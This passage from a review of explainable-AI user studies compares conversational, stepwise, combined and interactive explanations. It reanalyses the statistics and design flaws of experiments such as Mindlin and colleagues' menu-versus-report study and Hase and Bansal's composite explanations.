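Human experts are expensive, so a similar team tried to automate their part. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built EMCEE from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can discuss images. Few real conversations about explanations exist, so they had the model write its own. In each of five rounds, it produced 2,000 conversations, a filter removed answers that appeared to be false, and the model trained on the rest. A further adjustment discouraged it from repeating words.

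The filter classified only 79.5% of test statements correctly. Zhang and colleagues still found that removing it hurt the model's performance more than removing any other part of the method. They measured performance by comparing the model's replies with those of the human experts from the earlier study.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the model-selection test with 60 people in three equal groups. One group talked to EMCEE, one talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and a control group read the explanations for 15 minutes. The change in accuracy differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007). They report that EMCEE improved both accuracy and participants' ratings more than either alternative did.

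Only the result combined across the study's four explanation methods deserves much weight, because each method had just five people per group. Among those who saw LIME, accuracy rose from 36% to 44% with LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 36% to 32% with reading. Each person answered five questions, for 25 answers per group, so these changes amount to two more correct answers in the first group and one fewer in the second.

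The comparison between the two chatbots is still useful because both groups could ask whatever they liked. If only the chance to ask questions mattered, the two groups should have improved about equally. To explain why they didn't, Zhang and colleagues compared the chatbots' replies. Three people rated a sample of answers from each model and found EMCEE's more accurate on all three types of question: general questions about AI, questions about the explanation on screen and questions that went beyond it. EMCEE's answers were also easier to understand, especially those about the explanation on screen. The quality of the dialogue therefore seems to matter, not just the chance to ask questions. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so its results may understate what a current general-purpose model could do without special training.

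### From reading an explanation to catching an error

None of these experiments asked participants whether a prediction was wrong. The 2023 study of misreadings explained only cases the model had classified correctly. In the image experiments, the three networks always agreed, so participants compared models rather than judging single predictions. The Navigator's test concerned what people could learn from a chart.

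A correct reading can still be a step towards finding an error, because it can give the reader a reason to look at another explanation. For the man whose predicted risk of kidney injury jumped within a narrow band of creatinine values, the spike is visible in the what-if profile. A physician who believes that his attribution already shows how his risk changes with creatinine has no reason to open that profile. If she does open it, she also needs medical knowledge to recognise that his risk should not fall when his creatinine rises, and practice in reading charts would not give her that knowledge.

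Conversation could also make errors harder to catch. In the 2023 experiment with human experts, trust in the explanation method rose by almost 0.8 points on the seven-point scale among people who had talked to an expert, and hardly changed among those who had only read. The explanations in that study were sensible, so more trust may have been justified, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether it was. If a prediction were wrong but its explanation plausible, the same friendly and competent conversation might persuade a physician to accept a prediction she would otherwise have questioned.

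## The same explanations shown together or in steps

Nobody in the kidney-injury study saw all four charts at once. Such a group would have allowed Baniecki and colleagues to split the gain from one chart to four into two parts:

(four in steps − one) = (four at once − one) + (four in steps − four at once).

The first term on the right is the effect of having more explanations, and the second is the effect of receiving them in steps. The study measured only their sum, 13.6 percentage points. If people who saw all four charts at once had also scored 65.8%, the steps would have added nothing. If they had scored 60%, the steps would have added 5.8 points, and if they had scored 70%, the steps would have lowered the score by 4.2 points. Most experiments on combined explanations can estimate only the effect of having more of them.

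### Four methods at once

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict a model's output. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with the other data and a different kind:

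- **LIME:** an attribution with up to five features.
- **Anchor:** a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- **Decision boundary:** a series of small changes that leads to the opposite prediction.
- **Prototype:** the most similar example the model has learned, with the features that make it similar.
- **Composite:** all four together.

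In one simulation task, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other task, students saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

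Before seeing any explanations, students already scored about 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income data, where random guessing would give 50%. Without that first test, readers might credit the explanations with skill the students already had. Each combination of data and explanation also had only about four completed tests, so one or two strong students could have made a method look good. Subtracting their earlier scores removes much of that advantage. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was right half the time, because otherwise students could have done well by giving the true answer.

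The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
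| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Changes were statistically significant only for LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and prototypes on altered cases (p = 0.032). Among 20 tests, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no explanation worked. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have raised some of these figures.

The composite brought no significant gain in any column. On the income data, LIME alone raised accuracy by 11.3 points, while the composite, which included LIME, raised it by 0.3. The other three explanations may have distracted students from the useful one. But the difference between the two gains could also be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +25 points if their errors are independent. The interval for the composite's own change runs from about −10 to +11 points, so the experiment was too small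 to rule out a benefit from combining explanations.

All four explanations failed on one film review, so a student who saw them together would still have had little help. The model rated a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when three descriptive words were changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". LIME gave the changed words weights too small to suggest a reversal. The decision-boundary explanation reached a negative prediction through different changes, and the prototype was another review with no important words marked. After seeing explanations, students gave the right answer 7 times out of 13, and no method improved their accuracy on this item.

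Students nevertheless gave the composite some of the highest ratings for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction, at 4.5 out of 7 for reviews and 5.1 for income. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct answers, although their data could not rule out a modest link.

### Combinations that did help

In the strategy-game experiment that Dodge and colleagues summarised, only the group with both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. In the full report, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared everyone who saw reward bars, alone or with maps, with everyone who did not, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). These results suggest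 that each explanation may contribute something. However, the study did not directly compare people who had both explanations with people who had one, so it doesn't show how much a second explanation adds to the first.

The two explanations seemed to reveal different things. The agent wrongly expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the saliency maps.

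Participants also predicted each of the agent's 14 moves before seeing any explanation of it, using what they had learned from earlier moves. At three of these decisions, the group shown both explanations was least accurate and the group shown none was most accurate. Some participants shown both tried to account for everything they had seen, while those shown none used simpler reasoning, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as information overload, though they chose the three decisions after seeing the results.

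The time participants needed also suggests overload. At every decision, the group shown both maps and bars took longer than the time needed without explanations plus the extra time that maps and bars each added when shown alone. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) directly compares several explanations with one. In a laboratory study with 112 people and a fictional loan application, several counterfactuals improved objective understanding compared with a single one. A refused applicant who sees only that a higher income would have changed the decision may think that income is all that matters. A second counterfactual, showing that a smaller loan would also have changed it, would correct that. Several counterfactuals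 also share one format, so they may be easier to compare than the four different formats in Hase and Bansal's composite. Bove and colleagues added features to help readers compare the examples, and found some support for these features in participants' written answers.

*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment on recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or articles. The 277 participants saw a local explanation, a global one, both or neither. Those who saw both did better on understanding, trust and attitude towards the system than those who saw neither, but a single explanation might have done as well. The gain in understanding was linked to visual attention, and adding illustrations to the text could weaken the benefits, especially for how people rated the system.

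*Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier study, compared showing both explanations with showing only one. In its controlled experiment, 30 computer-science researchers used a system that recommends research papers. Having both explanations helped them explain how to improve the recommendations more than either alone did. But on a measure of efficiency, having both was less helpful than having the global explanation alone. The results are only suggestive because the sample was small, but they fit the game experiment, where a second explanation also added information but took more time.

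### When more detail hides a mistake

Extra information can also make a model's errors harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), through experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two or eight features, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two models made the same rounded prediction for every apartment except one, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms.

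The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many an apartment of that size would normally have. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. A careful reader should have lowered this estimate.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the model's weights corrected the inflated price less than those who did not (p = 0.003). Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, which is how a simulation task measures understanding, but this did not help them catch its mistake.

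The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median. For the less unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction in either experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model's price less when there was no message, but the difference was no longer significant when the message appeared.

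This supports the idea that participants had overlooked the odd layout, but it is weaker evidence that they had too much information, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose calculation is short. Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified, which a warning would also help with. The case for overload is stronger with eight features. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the data.

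### Whether steps reduce the load

Showing explanations in steps might help because each screen has less new information. A physician could look at the patient's record before any chart, read one chart without being distracted by the others, and stop once she has her answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

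Their third experiment offers indirect support, because it changed when people saw the model, not whether they saw its explanation in parts. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of every apartment before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the inflated price about as well as those who did not. Thinking about the apartment first may have helped them notice its odd layout. But they could also see their first estimate when they gave the final one, which may have kept them from moving too close to the model's price.

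Showing explanations in steps does not necessarily leave less on the screen at the end. In the kidney-injury study, every earlier chart stayed in view, and participants still warned of overload.

A fair test of showing explanations in steps would give everyone the same explanations and vary only the timing. Mindlin and colleagues gave one group a full report, but the other group also chose its own questions. Yao (2026) ran a closer test in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University rather than a peer-reviewed article.

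Seventy participants judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, saw a model's advice for 20 of them, and then judged again. Yao chose the items so that the model was wrong about ten of the 25. In the static display, colours marked how strongly each word had pushed the model towards "true" or "fake", based on Shapley values. In the stepwise display, participants clicked a button to reveal three highlighted words at a time, starting with the most influential. A third version showed the advice without highlights, and a fourth added a warning to the stepwise display that the model could fail.

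| Display | Final agreement with wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice | Final agreement with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60.7% | 32.1% | 91.4% |
| Static highlights | 61.4% | 32.9% | 91.0% |
| Stepwise highlights | 58.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% |
| Stepwise highlights and warning | 52.1% | 27.1% | 87.6% |

The static highlights did not visibly protect against wrong advice. The stepwise display led to fewer switches towards wrong advice (31 in 140 judgements, compared with 46), but final agreement with it was almost the same.

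These two measures differ because of participants' first answers. In Yao's counts, participants in the static condition initially disagreed with the wrong advice 100 times and then gave in 46 times (46%). In the stepwise condition, they initially disagreed 87 times and gave in 31 times (36%). Participants in the stepwise condition therefore had fewer chances to be misled, and they also gave in at a lower rate.

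Even that smaller share could be due to chance. In Yao's statistical model, the odds of adopting wrong advice were 0.71 times as high with the stepwise display as with the static one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.27, so the steps may have more than halved the odds or raised them somewhat. The warning further lowered agreement with wrong advice, but it also lowered agreement with right advice, so it may have made people more sceptical of advice in general rather than better at telling right from wrong.

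The stepwise display also increased confidence the most, by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.1 for the static display. Accuracy fell slightly, from 74.0% to 73.1%. Participants who received no advice finished with 73.4% accuracy.

The static display highlighted every available word, while the stepwise one stopped at the 24 most influential. Participants typically spent 7.8 seconds on the stepwise display and 4.0 on the static one. Revealing all 24 words took eight clicks, so someone who did so in 7.8 seconds spent less than a second on each step. That is hardly enough time to study the three words each step revealed. The clicking itself may have slowed people down enough to reconsider the advice.

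Each step also only showed more of the same attribution. In a drill-down sequence, the next explanation might instead show what the model would predict without the most influential word. Yao proposes comparing the stepwise display with a static one that stays on screen for the same time, which would separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the delay.

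## Choosing one's own questions instead of reading a full report

In Yao's stepwise display, participants chose when to see more highlighted words, but not which ones. Mindlin and colleagues gave people more control in an online experiment in April 2024. One group picked questions about a model from a menu and read the answers in a chat window. The other group read all the answers at once in a written report. The group that picked questions was later better at predicting the model's output (p = 0.004), but did not feel that they understood the model better.

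### A menu of seven questions

The model was a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was trained on the Adult dataset, a public set of records about individuals that is often used in machine-learning research. Given one person above the threshold and one below it, the model ranked them correctly about 90% of the time.

For each person they studied, the choosers could ask seven types of question:

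| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which features have the biggest impact on this prediction? | The three most important features, from LIME |
| Which have the smallest impact? | The least important feature, from LIME |
| How strong is each feature's influence? | A chart of all the LIME attributions |
| What would have to differ to switch the prediction? | Several counterfactual explanations |
| How much could change without switching it? | An Anchor rule: conditions under which the prediction stays the same |
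| What happens if one feature changes and the rest stay fixed? | The values that would switch the prediction |
| How are one feature's values distributed in the data? | The range and average, or a bar chart |

The sixth answer reduced a what-if profile to a sentence, such as one saying that a major investment gain would move the person above $50,000. Such a sentence shows a jump in the model's output only if the jump crosses the threshold between the two income classes.

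The report contained every answer the choosers could ask for, sorted by topic and in the same order as the menu.

Participants could not type their own questions, because Mindlin and colleagues wanted every question to get the right answer. A chatbot that handled free text would have had to process around 40,000 phrases for the new dataset.

### Three phases

Participants first judged the incomes of ten people without seeing any predictions or explanations. This showed how far common sense would take them.

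In the learning phase, participants studied ten more people. For each one, they made a guess before seeing the model's prediction, so that they would think about the case first. They then used the menu or the report, and immediately afterwards predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the same person, with the changes highlighted.

In the final phase, participants again predicted, without help, how the model would classify the ten people from the start. The people in the learning phase were copies of these ten with one to three features changed, so participants could do fairly well by remembering what the model had predicted for someone similar.

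Mindlin and colleagues settled on this design after a trial in which 80 computer science students had to predict diabetes. Some students looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and they found it hard to remember numerical thresholds that varied from case to case. The final experiment used income data with familiar features, mostly categories instead of numbers, so it tested explanations under fairly easy conditions.

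### A decoy feature and 93 exclusions

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The top 10% of scorers on the final test earned a bonus.

To catch participants who weren't paying attention, Mindlin and colleagues gave each person in the data a random value for "work life balance". The model did not use this feature, and the explanations always listed it as the least important. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who cited it as a reason for an answer in the final test, along with anyone who did not finish, failed the attention checks or rushed.

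This left 107 participants, 53 choosers and 54 report readers. Their average age was 41, and 97 of them rated their knowledge of machine-learning applications as moderate or lower. Mindlin and colleagues do not say how many people each rule removed or which group the removed people came from.

### How large the advantage was

The researchers did not compare the number of correct answers directly. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes the difficulty of each question into account. In the version they chose, the probability of a correct answer is

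P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance.

Mindlin and colleagues then compared the two groups' abilities with a Mann-Whitney test. This test pairs every chooser with every reader, which gives 53 × 54 = 2,862 pairs, and counts how often each side has the higher score. The published result is U = 998. Since the choosers scored higher overall, the readers must have won 998 pairs and the choosers 1,864. The chance that a random chooser beats a random reader is therefore

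1 − 998/2,862 = 0.65.

The article does not report this effect size, which is a recalculation. An even split would be 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 75%, so the advantage could be slight or quite large. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, 65% would correspond to an effect size d of about 0.55. That is close to the improvement in precision that Khanna and colleagues found when players followed a set procedure, and about half the improvement in recall.

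The article does not report how many more of the ten predictions people got right when they chose their own questions. If the standard deviation of scores was 1.5 to 2 correct answers, d = 0.55 would mean about one extra correct prediction.

The August 2024 preprint gives a slightly different figure, U = 1,002.99. Fitting the ability model involves some randomness, so the researchers ran it 100 times. In the preprint they averaged the test results, while in the published version they averaged each person's scores and then tested once. The choice hardly matters, because both figures give a chance of 65%.

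The p-value needs more care. If choosing made no difference, U would be about 1,431 on average, with a standard deviation of 160. The observed value is lower by

(1,431 − 998) ÷ 160 = 2.7 standard deviations.

Without a correction for ties, this gives p = 0.0035 for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the choosers did better, and p = 0.007 for a two-sided test, which also checks whether the readers did better. The article names the Mann-Whitney test but doesn't specify which form it used. Its p-values of 0.004 for the final test and 0.39 for the first test both fit the one-sided form; a two-sided test would give about 0.78 for the first test. The choosers' advantage in the final test is statistically significant under either form.

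On the first test, the split was nearly even (U = 1,387, or 48% against 52%). The groups therefore seem to have started with similar intuitions about income, though a sample this size could miss a modest difference.

### No difference in learning or felt understanding

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, in their confidence in the final test, or in their predictions during the learning phase. The first result fits the other experiments in which people were poor judges of what they had learned.

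The learning-phase result is harder to explain. Both groups did about equally well immediately after seeing the explanations, and the choosers did better only when they had to work without them. People may remember an answer better when they have asked for it. The altered cases in the learning phase may also have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, since each closely resembled a person whose prediction participants had just seen.

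With four outcomes, one could also be significant by chance. A strict correction would multiply the two-sided p-value by four, which gives 0.028. The experiment was also designed around the final test, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

### What else could explain the advantage

The exclusions are a more serious concern. The researchers excluded nearly half the recruits, and one of their rules depended on answers in the final test. A person who thinks that work-life balance affects the prediction may be inattentive, but may also have misunderstood the model, and the test was meant to measure that understanding.

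The rule may also have worked differently in the two groups. Every report stated that work-life balance was the least important feature, so a reader who cited it had probably skipped that line. A chooser saw this only after asking a suitable question. Choosers who asked few questions and learned little were therefore more likely to cite the decoy, and removing them would have raised their group's average.

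A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that both groups learned equally well, but that the exclusions removed the weakest 30% of choosers and a random selection of readers. In 30% of pairs, the reader would come from the weakest 30% and lose to the chooser. The remaining pairs would split evenly, so the choosers would win

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65

of all pairs, exactly the observed share. The real exclusions were probably less one-sided than this. Still, an analysis of everyone who finished the final test would have shown whether the advantage depended on them.

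The groups also differed in how much they had to read, so the advantage, if it is real, may not come from the freedom to choose. Two of the seven questions applied to each feature separately. If the model had eight features, for example, a full report would contain 5 + 2 × 8 = 21 answers for one person and 210 for all ten. Some of these would be repeats, since the distribution of ages in the data is the same for every person. Someone choosing their own questions could stop after three or four answers.

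The preprint notes that report readers often kept their original predictions after the learning phase. Their scores on the first and last tests were also correlated (r = 0.43), so those who began with good intuitions tended to finish ahead. This may have happened because many readers skimmed the report and relied on common sense. If so, a short report with the three most useful answers might have worked as well as the menu.

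The choosers may also have spent longer on the explanations, which could account for some of their advantage. Participants took a median of 26 minutes overall, but the article doesn't report separate times for the two groups.

The experiment also had no group that received the same questions one at a time in a fixed order, so it cannot show whether choosing is better than following a good sequence. Mindlin and colleagues say they do not know which aspect of the interaction helped, but suggest that the freedom to explore and the depth of engagement may have contributed. Separating these requires an experiment in which both groups see the same explanations and differ only in how much control they have over them.

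### The questions that high scorers asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the questions asked by the 15 choosers with the highest final scores and the 15 with the lowest. They used process mining, a technique businesses use to map the steps of a workflow, to chart how often one question followed another.

High scorers typically began with the most important features and then used what-if questions to examine single features. They asked more questions and varied the order. Low scorers more often went straight to a what-if question and stopped sooner. Both groups rated what-if questions the least useful.

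Mindlin and colleagues selected the two groups by their results, so the comparison cannot show that the order caused the learning, even though that order matches a drill-down sequence. A conscientious participant may both start with an overview and remember more, without one causing the other.

An invented example shows how easily this pattern can arise. Suppose that the order of questions has no effect, and that 80% of careful participants but only 40% of hurried ones start with the important features. If careful participants make up 12 of the 15 highest scorers and 3 of the 15 lowest, then the expected numbers who start with the important features are

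highest scorers: 12 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.40 = 10.8 of 15

lowest scorers: 3 × 0.80 + 12 × 0.40 = 7.2 of 15.

That is 72% compared with 48%, although the order had no effect. Leaving out the 23 participants in the middle also makes the difference look larger than it would across the whole group.

The layout of the menu makes this explanation more plausible. The question about the most important features came first, and the what-if question came sixth. Anyone who worked through the menu from top to bottom would have followed the "successful" order without any strategy. The report used the same order, but its readers scored lower than the people who chose their own questions. Order alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

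The number of what-if questions is also hard to interpret. One question was enough to learn the three most important features, but examining four features took four what-if questions. Participants who explored more would have asked more of them in any case.

The two versions of the paper define high and low scorers differently. In the preprint, the high group had improved by at least three points between the first and last tests, while the low group had not improved at all. Someone who started with nine correct answers out of ten could not have joined the high group, however well they understood the model. The published version uses final scores, which avoids this problem but favours people who had good intuitions from the start. It describes the groups as the top and bottom 15%, although 15 of 53 people is 28%. Both versions report much the same pattern, but their groups probably include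 many of the same people.

The published version adds a correlation of 0.51 between final scores and the number of questions about single features. By this measure, these questions account for about a quarter of the variation in scores (0.51² = 0.26). The preprint had reported no significant correlation of this kind. The new correlation uses all the choosers, not just the extremes, but it doesn't show whether the questions improved their understanding or whether people who understood more asked better questions.

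### The link to the drill-down scheme

Mindlin and colleagues see their high scorers as support for the scheme of Baniecki and colleagues. In the preprint, they wrote that this scheme begins with global feature importance, but the scheme's main example begins with an attribution for one footballer and ends with global importance. The published version drops the word "global", which is more accurate.

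The importance answers in the income experiment were local too, since LIME calculated them for one person at a time. In both the scheme and the high scorers' questions, feature importance comes before the profile of a single feature. The high scorers also asked somewhat more often how a feature's values were distributed, another follow-up the scheme allows after a profile.

The match may be looser than it appears, because Mindlin and colleagues describe the sequences by type of question and do not report whether people asked the what-if question about the feature that LIME had ranked highest. Someone who learned that investments mattered most and then asked about age would have followed the same order of question types without drilling down.

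### Specialists, mistakes and free questions

The participants were lay people, and the final test was a simulation task. Mindlin and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the model's right and wrong predictions, so we cannot conclude from the result whether participants who chose their own questions would have noticed the model's mistakes.

Choosing one's own questions could make model errors harder to detect, because a physician who finds the first answer convincing may not ask for another, whereas a full report would show her the rest. But a physician with a specific suspicion could check it immediately, without searching through 20 other answers.

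The menu's seven questions also left out the basics of machine learning and explanation methods, the topics people mostly asked about in the conversations that Zhang and colleagues recorded.

Letting people type their own questions would solve this problem only if the system understood them. In one example from *SimXAI* (2026), a chat agent responded to "Why?" by apologising for not being sure what the user meant. The paper compares two other chat systems that accept free text. Participants gave 227 correct answers with the newer system, also called SimXAI, and 138 with the older TalkToModel. They also reached correct answers faster and in fewer conversational steps with SimXAI, and 80% preferred it.

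The large gap between two systems built for the same purpose suggests that results from a menu may not carry over to a real chatbot. Mindlin and colleagues removed misunderstandings by design, so their experiment shows what choosing can achieve when every question gets a suitable answer. *SimXAI* compares two chat systems with each other, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a written report.

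The Bielefeld researchers have since moved towards more flexible dialogue. *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches* (Mindlin and Cimiano, 2025) covers the range from static explanations to free-form chat, and *Towards Co-Constructed Explanations* (Mindlin, Booshehri and Cimiano, 2025) presents a conversational system in which several software agents work together to adapt explanations. No 2026 title in the *Publications* list of TRR 318, the research programme behind the income experiment, obviously describes a repeat of the comparison between a menu and a report, though a title does not always show what a paper tested.

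According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, the project's second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029 and studies explanations in real organisations, with a focus on predictive policing. The researchers plan a system that monitors users and adapts explanations to their needs. The project description states that dialogue significantly improves understanding compared with static explanations. It does not mention that the participants were lay people working with income data. Police staff would be domain specialists who would need to recognise wrong predictions as well as anticipate the model's output.

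### Interactive explanations of bird photographs

Besides choosing questions, people can control how they view an explanation already on the screen. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 participants who had different levels of experience with machine learning and birdwatching.

Participants saw explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs. There were three types: heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are image regions that the model has learned to look for. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

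- Filtering: a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays: pointing at part of an explanation showed the name or location of the matching bird part.
- Counterfactuals: menus changed six parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and the prediction and explanation updated accordingly.

Every participant tried all 12 combinations, for about two minutes each, and named the most and least important parts of the bird. They rated overlays significantly better than the other versions for connecting the picture with meaningful parts, and generally preferred them to the static version and the counterfactuals. Half the participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming.

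Ratings of how well participants understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. The main results are ratings, rankings and interviews, so they provide little evidence about objective understanding. Panigrahi and colleagues also used mock-ups instead of explanations computed from a working model. This let them control what participants saw, but participants had no real model behaviour to learn.

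Participants had the most freedom with the counterfactual menus, but also the most trouble. Six parts with two options each made 64 possible birds, and 12 of the 24 participants found this version overwhelming. Because several changes could affect the explanation together, it was hard to tell which one was responsible.

In 61 of 72 trials, participants worked around this by changing one part, looking at the result and changing it back before trying another. In effect, they built a what-if profile by hand. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers allow only one change at a time, which would enforce this method.

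The counterfactuals also helped some participants understand the earlier static explanation. Its concept charts confused sixteen people, because a line through a concept meant that it did not appear in the photograph. Six participants worked out what the charts meant by editing the bird and watching the bars change. This evidence comes from observation and interviews, not from a comparison of test scores.

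Twenty participants also said that the counterfactuals helped them understand the model's reasoning beyond the photograph in front of them. This may be why people found the same tool both overwhelming and useful. For the tasks, they only had to name important parts of one bird, which was faster with an overlay.

Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interaction could also strengthen false beliefs. Someone convinced that the model looks at the beak could keep editing the picture until an explanation seems to confirm it, and then stop. A fixed set of edits would make this harder because it would include edits that contradict the belief. Panigrahi and colleagues did not test for this effect.

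## Changing only who chooses, or only the order

People who choose their own edits to a bird photograph see different explanations from people who work through a fixed set of edits. If those who choose later understand the model better, choosing may have helped them, or they may have seen more informative explanations. The same doubt applies to the menu experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, because its two groups read different text.

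In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to many earlier comparisons of interactive and static explanations. For example, in a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people better understood a model that assessed student applications when they could adjust its explanations with sliders. But moving a slider also shows how an explanation changes, which a static picture does not, and the people with sliders took longer. The improvement could have come from the control, the extra information or the extra time.

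### Giving one person what another chose

A yoked design removes the difference in content by letting one person choose freely, then giving a partner the same material in the same order.

*An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* describes a version with university students. One group chose the concept and story of each practice problem. Each student in the other group received the problems that a student in the first group had already chosen, in the same order, and could only press a button to move on. The researchers paired students with similar scores on an earlier test, so both began with similar knowledge.

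The same could be done with explanations. Suppose a physician opens an attribution, then a what-if profile of earlier admissions, then a histogram. Her yoked partner would see those three charts in that order. If a third group followed a sequence set by the designer, researchers could split the advantage of free exploration into two parts:

(own choice − set sequence) = (own choice − yoked) + (yoked − set sequence).

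If choosers scored 70% on a test, their partners 66% and the third group 60%, then 4 points of the choosers' 10-point lead over the third group would come from choosing and 6 from the charts they picked. A designer could keep those 6 points by building the popular charts into a fixed sequence.

Yoking gives both partners the same charts, but the charts may not be equally useful to them. The physician opened the profile of earlier admissions because she doubted that number. Her partner may have been wondering about haemoglobin instead. An advantage for choosers can therefore come from seeing charts that better match their doubts, as well as from the act of choosing.

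### Sliders for counterfactuals

Kölmel and colleagues gave everyone nearly the same information, though they did not use yoked pairs. Their 64 participants, tested in a laboratory in Karlsruhe, were all students of technical or engineering subjects, and nearly all had little or no knowledge of explainable AI. They studied a random forest that sorted artificial data into two classes. The data had five input features, labelled only A to E so that nobody could guess the rules from everyday knowledge. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

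Students could select any of ten data points, all of which the model put in the same class. At the press of a button, the software showed ten counterfactual explanations for the selected point. Students could press the button as often as they liked. They had 30 minutes, and only the settings behind the button differed between the groups:

- **Fixed settings:** every feature had the same weight in the search for counterfactuals.
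- **Random settings:** the software drew new weights at each press and left out each feature with a probability of 15%. Students could see the sliders but not move them.
- **Own settings:** students moved the sliders themselves and could exclude features.

The weights matter because they define what counts as a small change. The software measured the size of a change as

size = sum over features of (weight × |new value − old value| ÷ range of the feature).

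Suppose feature A runs from 0 to 100 and feature B from 0 to 20, and the prediction would switch if A rose by 20 or if B rose by 3. With weights of 1, the size of each change is its share of the feature's range, which is 20/100 = 0.20 for A and 3/20 = 0.15 for B. The smaller change ranks first, so B comes before A. Doubling B's weight raises its size to 0.30 and puts A first. A student who excludes B can find out whether the prediction can switch without changing it.

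After the 30 minutes, the students took a test of objective understanding. They had to say which features affected the outcome, predict the class of new data points, and choose the change most likely to reverse a classification. They also rated their understanding, confidence and satisfaction on seven-point scales, and their frustration and mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire.

| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings | F (2, 61) | p |
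|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | 0.23 | not significant |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | 3.33 | < 0.05 |
| Confidence | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 0.64 | not significant |
| Satisfaction | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.40 | not significant |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 10.89 | < 0.01 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 15.25 | < 0.01 |
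| Exploration score | 63 | 99 | 124 | 8.15 | < 0.001 |
| Seconds per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 | 8.60 | < 0.001 |

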